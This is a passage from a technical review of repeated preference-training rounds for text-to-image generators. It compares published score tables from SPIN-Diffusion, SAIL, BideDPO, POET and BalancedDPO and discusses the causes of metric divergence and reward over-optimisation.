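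Yuan and colleagues may have lowered the rate because higher ones did damage, in which case the loop was near its limit. A third round with the second round's settings would have shown whether this was so, but the paper doesn't include one.

The size of the third round's gain also depends on the baseline. SPIN-Diffusion's PickScore win rate rose from 86.6% to 87.0% against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, but from 56.8% to 62.4% against the researchers' own Diffusion-DPO model. The Diffusion-DPO model was much closer to SPIN-Diffusion in quality, so more of the comparisons were near-ties in which a small shift could change the winner.

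### Selection and simpler training

Every score in the first table comes from the best of five images, the one with the highest mean across the same four scores. Picking the best image raises the scores less if the generator's images become more alike, so the table could understate how much the average image improved in later rounds.

Wu and colleagues compared the released SPIN-Diffusion generator with their own tuning method. They also used 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, but averaged the scores of all five images per prompt instead of making this selection. They don't state which round the released version came from, but it was probably the last.

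| Score | Total gain, best of five | Total gain, average image |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Aesthetic | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| ImageReward | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| HPSv2 | 0.0060 | 0.0090 |

Selection raised the scores a great deal, but the improvement is of similar size with or without it. Only one version was rescored, so we can't tell how much of the gain for an average image came from each round. Wu and colleagues also measured CLIPScore, which fell from 0.337 to 0.331.

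Some of the gain doesn't require repeated rounds. When Yuan and colleagues simply trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images, it scored 1.105 on ImageReward and 0.2749 on HPS, about the same as two rounds of SPIN-Diffusion. On the HPSv2 prompts, its ImageReward of 1.155 was higher than the 1.129 SPIN-Diffusion reached after three rounds. SPIN-Diffusion did clearly better on PickScore (22.00 against 21.45) and on the aesthetic predictor (6.25 against 5.95).

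A separate experiment provides the best evidence that a new round matters. Starting from the round-one generator, the researchers either began round two or continued round one, which still used the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the losing images and as the reference model. Continuing round one lowered PickScore and HPS and did not consistently improve the aesthetic score, which may explain why the first round lasted only 50 steps. Round two did much better. Because round two changed both the losing images and the reference model, the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does rule out longer training as the only reason round two helped.

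### SAIL on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In SAIL, He and colleagues first trained the generator on 50,000 human-labelled pairs (the seed stage). Over the next three rounds, they added no new outside data, and the generator labelled its own images. They ranked these images by comparing the current generator's denoising errors with those of a fixed earlier model, and they set the ratio of human to self-labelled pairs at 0.25 in each round.

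| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Seed stage | 20.80 (+0.18) | 0.072 (+0.085) | 5.42 (+0.04) | 26.38 (+0.17) |
| Round 1 | 20.89 (+0.09) | 0.114 (+0.042) | 5.46 (+0.04) | 26.49 (+0.11) |
| Round 2 | 20.95 (+0.06) | 0.173 (+0.059) | 5.47 (+0.01) | 26.65 (+0.16) |
| Round 3 | 21.00 (+0.05) | 0.233 (+0.060) | 5.49 (+0.02) | 26.75 (+0.10) |

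PickScore gains shrink throughout, while ImageReward gains fall after the seed stage and then recover. Whether another round looks worthwhile therefore depends on the metric used.

Larger prompt sets explain part of the recovery. Round one used 10,000 prompts, and rounds two and three used 20,000 each. Per 10,000 prompts, ImageReward rose by 0.042, 0.030 and 0.030 over the three rounds, and PickScore by 0.09, 0.03 and 0.025. With this adjustment, no score gained more in round two than in round one, though ImageReward's gain held steady between rounds two and three. The adjustment is crude, since twice as many prompts need not produce twice the gain.

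On the other test, the HPSv2 benchmark, round two also added more than round one or round three in all four prompt styles (anime, concept art, paintings and photographs). For photographs, the gains were 0.09 in round one, 0.15 in round two and 0.05 in round three.

The steady ImageReward gains also do not carry over to PartiPrompts. There, ImageReward rose from 0.195 after the seed stage to 0.266 and then 0.320, but fell to 0.307 in the last round. PickScore also slipped in that round, from 21.62 to 21.61, while the aesthetic score and HPSv2 continued to rise. The paper numbers the rounds in this test 2, 3 and 4, but describes only three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so these are probably the same generators.

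Diffusion-DPO, trained once on all of Pick-a-Pic with about 17 times as many human-labelled pairs as SAIL used, scored 21.07 on PickScore, 0.206 on ImageReward, 5.48 on the aesthetic predictor and 26.57 on HPSv2. After three rounds, SAIL scored slightly lower on PickScore and higher on the other three metrics. By these scores, three rounds of self-labelling made up for having roughly 800,000 fewer human-labelled pairs, although no human raters compared the two models.

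### A larger generator and a stronger start

He and colleagues also ran two self-labelled rounds on SDXL, again with 10,000 prompts in the first and 20,000 in the second.

| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| Seed stage | 22.40 (+0.27) | 0.871 (+0.181) | 6.04 (0.00) | 27.08 (+0.28) |
| Round 1 | 22.53 (+0.13) | 0.936 (+0.065) | 6.08 (+0.04) | 27.21 (+0.13) |
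| Round 2 | 22.51 (−0.02) | 0.984 (+0.049) | 6.16 (+0.08) | 27.32 (+0.11) |

Here, PickScore got most of its gain from the human labels and had stopped rising by round two. The human labels did not raise the aesthetic score, but each self-labelled round then raised it by more than the one before.

In another experiment, the researchers began with the Diffusion-DPO model trained on all of Pick-a-Pic and ran two rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from a different collection, JourneyDB. Despite the better starting point, the gains were at least as large as in the first two rounds of the main run. PickScore rose by 0.09 and then 0.11, compared with 0.09 and 0.06 in the main run, and ImageReward rose by 0.071 and then 0.154, compared with 0.042 and 0.059.

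A likely reason is that the generator labelled its own images. It had been trained on far more human choices, so it could probably rank those images more accurately and improve more from each pair. The change of prompts may also have contributed. In either case, when a generator labels its own images, a low score before a round doesn't reliably predict how much the round will add.

### What the human pairs contribute

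He and colleagues repeated round two without mixing in any human-labelled pairs.

| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2 with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2 without them | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

The paper calls the result a significant drop, but only PickScore fell below its round-one level. ImageReward kept almost three quarters of its gain and HPSv2 a little over a third. More worryingly, without the human pairs, images made from different random noise became similar, the generator's confidence in its own preferences often exceeded 90%, and its labels became less accurate than in round one. A further round would have started from worse labels and less varied images.

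The experiment also raises doubt about how much of the main run's gains came from the generator's own labels. Each round trained again on some of the original human pairs with a new reference model, and this alone can raise scores, as it did in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Without a control run that used only the 50,000 human pairs and replaced the reference model after each round, the gains can be attributed only to the combined procedure.

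Two more comparisons cover only round one. In one, the researchers paired two random images instead of the best and worst of eight. This makes the expected reward gap within a pair about 2.5 times smaller, but ImageReward still rose by 0.034, compared with 0.042 for best-and-worst pairs. The HPSv2 gain shrank more, from 0.11 to 0.02.

In the other, the LAION aesthetic predictor chose the winners. The aesthetic score rose by 0.11, nearly three times its gain with self-labelling, but ImageReward rose by only half its self-labelling gain, and HPSv2 fell slightly, from 26.38 to 26.35. How much a round appears to help therefore depends heavily on whether the evaluation includes the scorer that made the labels.

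### A loop that got worse in round four

In *BideDPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a longer loop on a harder task. Their generator, a version of FLUX with an add-on called Union-Pro2, receives a prompt and a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene should be. The two can conflict, for instance when the depth map shows the outline of one object and the prompt describes another.

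In each round, the current generator produced 5,000 new training samples, each with two preference pairs. In the first pair, both images followed the depth map, but only the winner matched the prompt. In the second, both matched the prompt, but the winner followed the depth map more closely. The loss gave more weight to whichever pair the generator was currently handling worse.

The researchers tested every round on the same 100 cases and used a vision-language model to check whether each image matched its prompt. The combined error below is the depth error, doubled for any image that failed this check.

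| Generator | Images matching the prompt | Depth error | Combined error | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 177.0 | 272.4 | 0.2748 |
| Round 1 | 84 | 164.0 | 195.7 | 0.2924 |
| Round 2 | 85 | 158.9 | 195.5 | 0.2947 |
| Round 3 | 88 | 159.6 | 190.3 | 0.2957 |
| Round 4 | 86 | 166.3 | 202.4 | 0.2939 |

The gains are tiny after round one, and all four measures get worse in round four. Both errors end higher than after round one, which is better evidence of a decline than the success count's drop of only two images. However, the four measures aren't independent evidence, because they all describe the same 100 pictures. Choosing round three as the final model based on these cases also makes its result look slightly better than it would on new ones.

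The first round's gain is larger than the later ones partly because that round included ordinary training as well as preference training. Zhou and colleagues first trained the generator in the ordinary way on the winners, which alone raised the number of matching images from 49 to 70. Preference training then added 14 more and reduced the depth error from 262 to 164. The round-one generator's success rate was 84% according to both human raters and the automatic judge, so the large first gain does not depend on the automatic judge.

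A second round of DPO also added little for Show-o, a generator that represents an image as discrete tokens and fills in many of them at each step. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025) reports that one round improved Show-o's GenEval score by 9%, and a second round, with new images for the same prompts, raised the total improvement to 11%.

Newer large generators are also trained with DPO, but people choose the pairs. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators picking the best and worst of several images for each prompt. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes training on human-labelled pairs, with extra loss terms for the generator's errors on the winning and losing images. If developers collected fresh human labels in every round, the labels would not repeat the generator's mistakes, so gains might last longer than they did in SAIL.

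### How far the curves agree

The first stage of training produced more than an equal share of the PickScore gain in every SPIN-Diffusion and SAIL run. This pattern is less consistent for the other scores. The table shows the share of each score's total gain that came from the first stage, which for SAIL is the training on human pairs.

| Loop | Stages | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
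|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN-Diffusion | 3 | 58% | 64% | 73% | 48% |
| SAIL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4 | 47% | 34% | 36% | 31% |
| SAIL, SDXL | 3 | 71% | 61% | 0% | 54% |
| SAIL, started from all human pairs | 3 | 69% | 49% | 45% | 60% |

If gains were equal, each stage would contribute 33% of the total in a loop of three and 25% in a loop of four. The first stage's share is higher in nearly every case, with the aesthetic score on SDXL as the exception. The first stage also added the most new information from outside the generator. In SAIL, it was the only stage built entirely on human choices, and in SPIN-Diffusion, it was the first to train the generator on images from better models. A large first gain would therefore be likely even if later rounds lost none of their effectiveness.

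Fitting a curve to the later rounds doesn't show where the scores will level out. SAIL's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the smoothest series available, yet each formula below, with $n$ as the number of the self-labelled round, matches all the published scores from the seed stage to round three to two decimals.

| Gain in round $n$ | Behaviour | PickScore predicted after round 13 |
|---|---|---|
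| $0.09 \times 0.7^{\,n-1}$ | Levels out at 21.10 | 21.10 |
| $0.182/(n+1)$ | Slows down but never levels out | 21.21 |
| $0.05 + 0.04 \times 0.2^{\,n-1}$ | Settles at a steady 0.05 per round | 21.50 |

After ten more rounds, the first formula predicts a further gain of about 0.10 and the third a gain of about 0.50. None of the formulas allows for a decline like the one in Zhou and colleagues' fourth round. More decimal places would not help much in telling the formulas apart, because the number of prompts doubled after round one, and fitting a formula to all three rounds counts the effect of that change as part of the trend. To do that, researchers would need a longer loop with the same learning rate and the same number of prompts and training steps in every round.

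## When one score rises and another falls

In SAIL's last round on SDXL, ImageReward rose while PickScore fell slightly. This is metric divergence, where two metrics move in opposite directions from one round to the next. It can have several causes that call for different responses, though researchers often read it as a sign of over-optimisation. Two longer loops, one on an image generator and one on a model that rewrites prompts, show how hard it is to tell the causes apart.

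### Four rounds on Janus-Pro

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, ran four rounds of DPO on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, using 5,600 training prompts from T2I-CompBench. The model generated four images per prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest HPS scores formed the pair. Each round after the first used newly generated pairs and an updated reference model.

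The researchers tested every version on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts ("a photo of ...") they had not used in training. The third column below is the average of the five T2I-CompBench categories other than spatial relations.

| Generator | T2I-CompBench | Without spatial | Spatial | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 42.22 | 20.23 | 78.04 |
| Round 1 | 53.90 | 59.62 | 25.29 | 77.31 |
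| Round 2 | 55.07 | 59.27 | 34.05 | 77.63 |
| Round 3 | 55.19 | 59.22 | 35.05 | 78.16 |
| Round 4 | 55.28 | 59.23 | 35.51 | 77.45 |

The average T2I-CompBench score kept rising after the first round, but only because of the spatial category. In round two the spatial score rose by 8.76 points, which alone would have raised the six-category average by 1.46, but the average rose by only 1.17. The other five categories fell overall, and their average was highest after round one. Colour, for example, fell from 85.25 to 85.14 in round two, and complex prompts fell from 40.89 to 39.58.

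Even the spatial gain is doubtful. Tong and colleagues also ran five single rounds with either more images per prompt or more prompts, and the spatial score ranged from 25.93 to 36.44, with no steady trend in either setting. Round one's 25.29 is lower than all five and may have been unlucky. If it had matched their average of 31.36, round two would have added 0.16 points to T2I-CompBench instead of 1.17. GenEval's position category, which tests a similar ability, fell from 76.25 to 67.25 in round one and had recovered only to 68.75 by round four.

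GenEval's overall score stayed within a point of where it began, but some of its component scores changed more. Between rounds one and four, counting rose from 48.12 to 57.81, while colour fell from 89.36 to 84.31. The researchers attribute the drop in the overall score after round three to overfitting to the preference data, but the drop is only 0.71 points, which sampling error alone could produce.

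### A loop that trains the prompt rewriter

*POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) left the image generator frozen and used DPO to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts. In each round, the rewriter produced five versions of each of 10,000 prompts, and the generator made an image from each version. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, compared the images two at a time on quality and how well they matched the original prompt. The rewrites with the highest and lowest total scores formed the preference pair, and the current rewriter became the reference model for the next round.

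GPT-4o then scored images made from rewritten test prompts. The scores for image quality, aesthetics and prompt alignment all rose for six rounds. After that, quality and aesthetics fell while alignment kept rising, and the average of the three fell.

Because the generator never changed, the decline must come from the wording of the prompts, which grew steadily longer during training. By round six, for example, "city skyline in visual novel" had become a description of a futuristic city at dusk with neon-lit skyscrapers, busy streets, anime-style characters and dialogue boxes. Chen and colleagues note that longer prompts went with higher win rates, but both increased during training, so the correlation does not show that longer prompts caused the higher win rates.

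They offer two explanations for the split after round six. One is a trade-off between alignment and the other two goals. The other is overfitting, because the training set held about 60,000 prompts and six rounds of 10,000 used them all, so from round seven the rewriter trained on prompts from earlier rounds. Since this reuse began exactly when the scores separated, the curves alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

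People judged the finished rewriter but did not compare one round with another, so their judgements don't show whether later rounds improved on earlier ones either. For the generator FLUX.1-dev, they preferred images from rewritten prompts to images from the originals in 55.2% of comparisons on quality, 56.1% on aesthetics and 61.8% on alignment. GPT-4o preferred them in 52.3%, 56.1% and 65.8% respectively. These similar figures support GPT-4o as a judge of the finished rewriter.

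### Five causes and a test for each

| Cause | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | The model exploits errors in the training scorer | Ask people, or a scorer trained on separate data, to compare the two rounds on the goal the training scorer stands for |
| Real trade-off | Progress on one goal costs progress on another | Change the weight of each goal in the labels and see whether any mixture improves both |
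| Overfitting to prompts | The gains apply mainly to prompts like those used in training | Apply one metric to training prompts and to new ones, or repeat the round with new prompts |
| Biased evaluator | The evaluation score falls although the images are no worse | Ask people to check the images whose scores changed most |
| Noise | The change is due to chance | Generate the test images again with other random seeds, and repeat the training run |

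Every cause in the table could explain a fall in a held-out score, so the fall alone does not show which is responsible. Several causes may also act at once. Identifying them matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. New prompts help reduce overfitting but do not correct a scorer's errors, and a better scorer cannot remove a real conflict between two goals.

### Exploiting the scorer's errors

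The best-known examples of over-optimisation in image generators come from reinforcement learning on a single score. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and rewards the finished image. The rewards included file size after compression and the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor. The predictor only estimates human taste, so a generator can raise the predicted score without making pictures that people like more. A generator cannot over-optimise file size in the strict sense, because file size is what the researchers wanted to change.

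*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods after each had reached an aesthetic score of about 7. Matching the training score matters because a method that has learned less would otherwise look safer. DDPO's pictures had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. The researchers also plotted scores not used in training against the score being optimised. Their own method, TDPO, which estimates a reward for every denoising step, did better than DDPO in this comparison. It also did better on animals that were not in the training prompts.

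In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) later trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with both methods on 40 prompts about animals. They compared the results with those of their own method, DAV, which repeatedly searches for high-scoring images and trains on them. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Generator | Aesthetic (training score) | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
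|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

All three methods clearly reduced diversity. The fall in ImageReward is less certain, because DDPO's results had a standard deviation of 1.01 across the three runs, which is larger than the fall itself. DAV reached a much higher aesthetic score and kept ImageReward near its original level. Any drop in ImageReward under DDPO and TDPO was therefore not an unavoidable result of raising the aesthetic score on these prompts.

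In a separate experiment on designing DNA sequences, Lee and colleagues used a cleaner test for over-optimisation. They trained two scorers of the same kind on separate parts of the data. They used one to train the generator and the other to evaluate it. If the first score rises and the second does not, the generator has exploited errors peculiar to the first scorer. Developers of image generators could do the same with two preference scorers trained on different people's choices. The test would still not detect errors common to both sets of data, such as a general human preference for attractive faces.

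Tong and colleagues tracked the two benchmarks but not HPS itself, so it is hard to say whether over-optimisation contributed to the results on Janus-Pro. Their runs with more images per prompt give indirect evidence, because choosing from more images selects more strongly for whatever HPS scores highly, including by mistake. Increasing the number of images from 4 to 16 lowered T2I-CompBench from 53.90 to 52.85 and GenEval from 77.31 to 75.30. The T2I-CompBench average without the unstable spatial category also fell, from 59.62 to 58.24. These drops are consistent with over-optimisation, but pairs that are too easy to tell apart could also have made the training less effective.

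### Goals that conflict

Jiang and colleagues provide the most complete evidence on how training on one score affects the others. They used DrPO, their alternative to DPO for one-step generators, to tune SD-Turbo on four scores separately and on three mixtures, then evaluated the tuned models on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The HPSv2 values are higher than usual for that scorer and are comparable only with one another.

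| Training score | PickScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.05 | 0.58 | 35.80 |
| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 6.39 | 1.01 | 35.24 |
| CLIPScore | 21.04 | 28.62 | 5.49 | 0.33 | 36.82 |
| HPS | 21.13 | 27.82 | 5.40 | 0.56 | 39.42 |
| ImageReward | 21.54 | 23.98 | 6.31 | 1.63 | 32.56 |
| CLIPScore + PickScore | 23.01 | 28.60 | 6.33 | 1.01 | 37.36 |
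| Aesthetic + PickScore | 22.78 | 23.61 | 7.43 | 0.85 | 31.38 |
| CLIPScore + aesthetic + PickScore | 22.94 | 27.18 | 7.06 | 1.07 | 35.08 |

Training on PickScore raised that score from 21.88 to 23.40. ImageReward and the aesthetic score also rose, but HPSv2 fell from 35.80 to 35.24. A researcher would therefore have seen a success if the held-out metric was ImageReward, but might have suspected over-optimisation in the same generator if it was HPSv2.

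HPSv2 fell when training used PickScore alone, but training on PickScore and CLIPScore together raised all five scores, including HPSv2, and kept about three quarters of the gain in PickScore. At this level, raising PickScore therefore did not require lowering HPSv2.

The aesthetic score and CLIPScore were harder to improve together. Adding the aesthetic score to PickScore lowered CLIPScore to 23.61, well below its starting level. When CLIPScore was also included in the mixture, it rose above that level, but the aesthetic gain shrank by about a quarter.

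Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in the POET experiments, changing what the judge rewarded. The figures are win rates for images made by FLUX.1-schnell against images from DALL-E 3, an older image generator, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Goals in the reward | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 46.9% | 31.4% | 41.9% |
| Quality and alignment | 49.4% | 47.6% | 56.1% |
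| Alignment only | 36.4% | 46.1% | 56.3% |
| Quality, alignment and aesthetics | 49.5% | 81.8% | 42.4% |

Rewarding aesthetics raised the aesthetics win rate by 34 points but lowered alignment by 14 points. The researchers found that this version of the rewriter often added objects and ornament, which drew attention away from the main subject. Their standard training ran for at most six rounds, so the conflict probably does not depend on reusing prompts. A trade-off is therefore also a plausible explanation for the scores moving in opposite directions after round six.

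Rewarding quality and alignment still improved all three measures compared with no rewriting. Early in a loop, the model can fix faults that hurt every goal, such as prompts too vague to produce a good picture. Once it has fixed them, it may be able to improve on one goal only by doing worse on another. A divergence that appears only in late rounds could therefore come from a real trade-off as well as from over-optimisation.

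Leaving a goal out of the reward can also lower the score for that goal. Without the quality reward, quality fell to 36.4%, about ten points lower than with no rewriting.

### Gains tied to the training prompts

On Janus-Pro, the evidence for overfitting to prompts is stronger than the small drop in round four suggests. Tong and colleagues used HPS to select the best of four images for each GenEval prompt, which raised the GenEval score from 78.04 to 82.14 without any training. But when they trained the generator on HPS's selections for T2I-CompBench prompts, its GenEval score fell to 77.31. HPS could evidently identify better images on GenEval, so its errors are unlikely to fully explain why what the generator learned from T2I-CompBench prompts did not carry over to GenEval.

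More varied prompts seemed to help. The researchers had GPT-4o write new prompts in the style of T2I-CompBench and ran single rounds of DPO with two and three times as many prompts. GenEval scores were 78.88 and 79.25, compared with 77.31 for the original set and 78.16 for the best of the repeated rounds. These differences are small but consistent with overfitting to prompts.

The choice of scorer also affected how well the gains carried over. Selecting images with ImageReward gave a GenEval score of 82.41 without training, and selecting them with UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, gave 84.49. After one round of DPO with each scorer, the generators scored 77.67 and 80.03 respectively. The three scorers ranked in the same order with and without training, though three scorers would do so by chance one time in six. Still, developers can use image selection as a first check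 on a scorer because it requires no training.

The timing of the split in the prompt rewriter's scores suggests overfitting, but the continued rise in alignment counts against it. GPT-4o judged the rewriter on test prompts that were not in the training set. If the rewriter had only become too specialised in the training prompts, alignment on new ones should have fallen too. A seventh round with 10,000 new prompts would have tested this directly. If quality and aesthetics had still fallen, reusing prompts could not have been the cause.

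### A misleading evaluator, or chance

Chen and colleagues also tried their rewriter with Janus-Pro, and the benchmarks gave opposite results. Its GenEval score fell from 79% to 68%, and its counting score within GenEval fell from 59% to 38%. But on T2I-CompBench++, a later version of T2I-CompBench, its counting score rose from 0.44 to 0.60 and its colour score from 0.53 to 0.79.

DPO probably did not cause the fall in the GenEval score. A language model that rewrote the prompts using only instructions and examples, with no preference training, also lowered the score to 68%. The researchers suspect that Janus-Pro had overfitted to GenEval before they began. If so, the original score overstates the model's ability, and a change in prompt style could lower the score without making the model worse. People could check this by counting the objects in the images that GenEval marked wrong.

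If the researchers are right, the four-round experiment is also harder to interpret. The DPO training did not include GenEval prompts, but Janus-Pro's earlier training may have. If so, the GenEval score could stay roughly flat even if the model improved on other prompts.

Scores can also diverge by chance. If a round changes nothing and five unrelated scores each move up or down at random, all five will move in the same direction only 6% of the time. In the other 94% of such rounds, at least one score rises while another falls. Real scores are correlated, which lowers that figure, but researchers who report many metrics should expect some of them to disagree.

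Using more test images reduces only part of this noise. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the 14-point loss of alignment in the POET experiment is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. But training runs with the same settings can also produce different generators, as the three DDPO runs did. Measuring those differences requires repeating the training.

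### When every score rises

Agreement between scores does not prove that a generator is improving. Jiang and colleagues compared DrPO with DRaFT, which adjusts the generator by following the scorer's gradient, the direction in which changing the image raises the score fastest. Both methods started from SD-Turbo and used PickScore as the target.

| Generator | PickScore, Pick-a-Pic | Aesthetic, Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic | PickScore, PartiPrompts |
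|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.88 | 6.05 | 0.58 | 22.29 |
| DRaFT | 24.69 | 6.82 | 0.96 | 23.07 |
| DrPO | 23.49 | 6.49 | 0.95 | 22.99 |

DRaFT raised every score and had the highest result on each. But its images tended to have visible defects, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that compared the images in pairs, preferred DrPO's. The researchers had instructed Qwen3-VL to penalise malformed bodies and messy textures and not to choose an image just because it was glossier or more saturated. Its preference therefore partly reflects those criteria, but they are reasonable, and the three scorers evidently gave them too little weight.

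Comparing how much a score rises on different prompt sets can reveal a problem that checking only whether it rises would miss. Both methods trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts, and DRaFT's lead in PickScore was 1.20 on test prompts from the same collection but only 0.08 on PartiPrompts. Its score went up on both sets, but most of its extra gain did not carry over to the different prompts. With the larger SDXL-Turbo, the lead shrank only from 0.79 to 0.63.

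Scores also agree when they share an error, which is a particular risk with scorers built on CLIP. Adding another CLIP-based scorer then makes the result look more convincing without making it more reliable.

### Voting among scorers

One way to protect goals that a single scorer leaves out is to pick the winning image by a vote among several scorers. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used four scorers (HPS, CLIPScore, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor) on pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic. The image with more votes became the winner, and training used the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The method also copied the current generator into the reference model every 100 steps in a 2,000-step run.

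Voting removes the problem of different scales but discards the size of each preference, so an image that scores slightly higher on three scorers beats one that scores far higher on the fourth. Four scorers can also tie, and under the paper's formula a tied pair has no effect on training. If the scorers voted independently and at random, 37.5% of pairs would tie.

The labels probably improve only modestly. In the earlier example, three scorers are each right 62% of the time, and their majority would be right only about 68% of the time, even if their errors were unrelated.

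The next table gives the share of comparisons that each tuned generator won against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Source of the labels | HPS | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (Diffusion-DPO) | 70.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| HPS alone | 89.9% | 49.5% | 56.9% | 14.5% |
| CLIPScore alone | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| PickScore alone | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
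| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Majority voting was the only one of these automatic labelling methods to improve all four scores. Its main advantage over summing standardised scores was a higher CLIPScore.

The rows for single scorers are harder to explain. Labels from CLIPScore made HPS collapse, but training SD-Turbo on CLIPScore raised HPSv2. Whether two scores conflict therefore depends on the generator and the training method as well as on the scorers. At least one of these runs also failed to improve the score it was trained on, since the generator trained on labels from PickScore lost to the original on PickScore.

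Voting alone did not produce this result. With a fixed reference model, the generator trained on the majority vote had a win rate of 63.0% on HPS and only 47.1% on PickScore, both lower than ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Updating the reference model without voting gave 82.5% on HPS but 46.1% on PickScore and 43.4% on the aesthetic score. This fits the theory that a moving reference model amplifies whatever preference the labels encode. Other scores can fall behind when the labels favour one score, and the gains are more even when the labels reflect several.

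The evaluation probably overstates the method's gains. The four scorers that voted on the labels were also used to measure the results, so any error they share would count as progress. Tamboli and colleagues made five images for each prompt and took the highest value of each score separately. The best aesthetic score and the best CLIPScore could come from different images, so a generator could win on all four scores without making a single image that was good in every respect.

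The scores also diverged somewhat on SDXL, even with voting. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the tuned generator won 98% of HPS comparisons with the original but 44% of aesthetic comparisons. On HPSv2's prompts, the figures were 97% and 42%. The aesthetic score improved only on PartiPrompts, with a win rate of 66%. Diffusion-DPO had lower aesthetic win rates, between 14% and 26%. A stricter test would leave one of the four scorers out of the vote, use it only for evaluation, and repeat the experiment for each of the others.

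## Updating the scorer between rounds

An ensemble of scorers is still trained only before the first round. Developers can instead update the scorer as the generator changes, so that its labels stay accurate on images unlike its original training data.

### Why a fixed scorer becomes less reliable

One reason to update the scorer is that the generator starts to produce images unlike those the scorer was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the scorer learns to reward length, and it still does so for answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.

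The other reason is that the remaining defects become subtler. In an early pair, one image might show a hand with six fingers and the other a normal hand. A few rounds later, both hands may have five fingers and differ only in how naturally the fingers bend. The scorer's training data may contain few comparisons this subtle.

Developers can sometimes supplement the scorer instead of replacing it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators trained on many different scorers end up making images with visible artefacts that still score highly. Combining several scorers helped only partly, but adding a small one trained on a few curated examples to penalise artefacts made the images clearly more realistic. Developers need to know which fault the existing scorer misses to make this kind of repair.

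### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring over-optimisation requires many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a language reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward. They then optimised a language model for the proxy reward and tracked both scores.

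The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, a measure of how far training has moved the model. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements, and this β is not the one used in DPO. A larger β means the gold reward peaks sooner and falls faster. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed.

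Random scoring errors alone cannot explain the fall in the gold reward, because they slow its rise without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data.

They then worked out what should happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh labels in each of $k$ rounds. Each round covers a distance of $d/k$ and adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$. Over $k$ rounds, the total is

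$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Splitting the same total distance into two rounds instead of one adds $\beta d\log 2$, or $0.69\beta d$, to the gold reward. A third round adds another $0.41\beta d$ and a fourth adds $0.29\beta d$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $d$ is 7.39. A single round then goes so far past the peak that the gold reward falls back to zero. Over the same distance, the gold reward is 5.1 with two rounds, 8.1 with three and 10.2 with four.

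These gains shrink only because a fixed total distance is divided among the rounds. If every round covered as much distance as the first, the formula would give the same gain each time, however many rounds were run. This result is implausible, and it follows from assuming that α and β stay constant, so that each new reward model is as useful to the improved language model as the first was to the original. The formula also assumes that the distances covered in separate rounds add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

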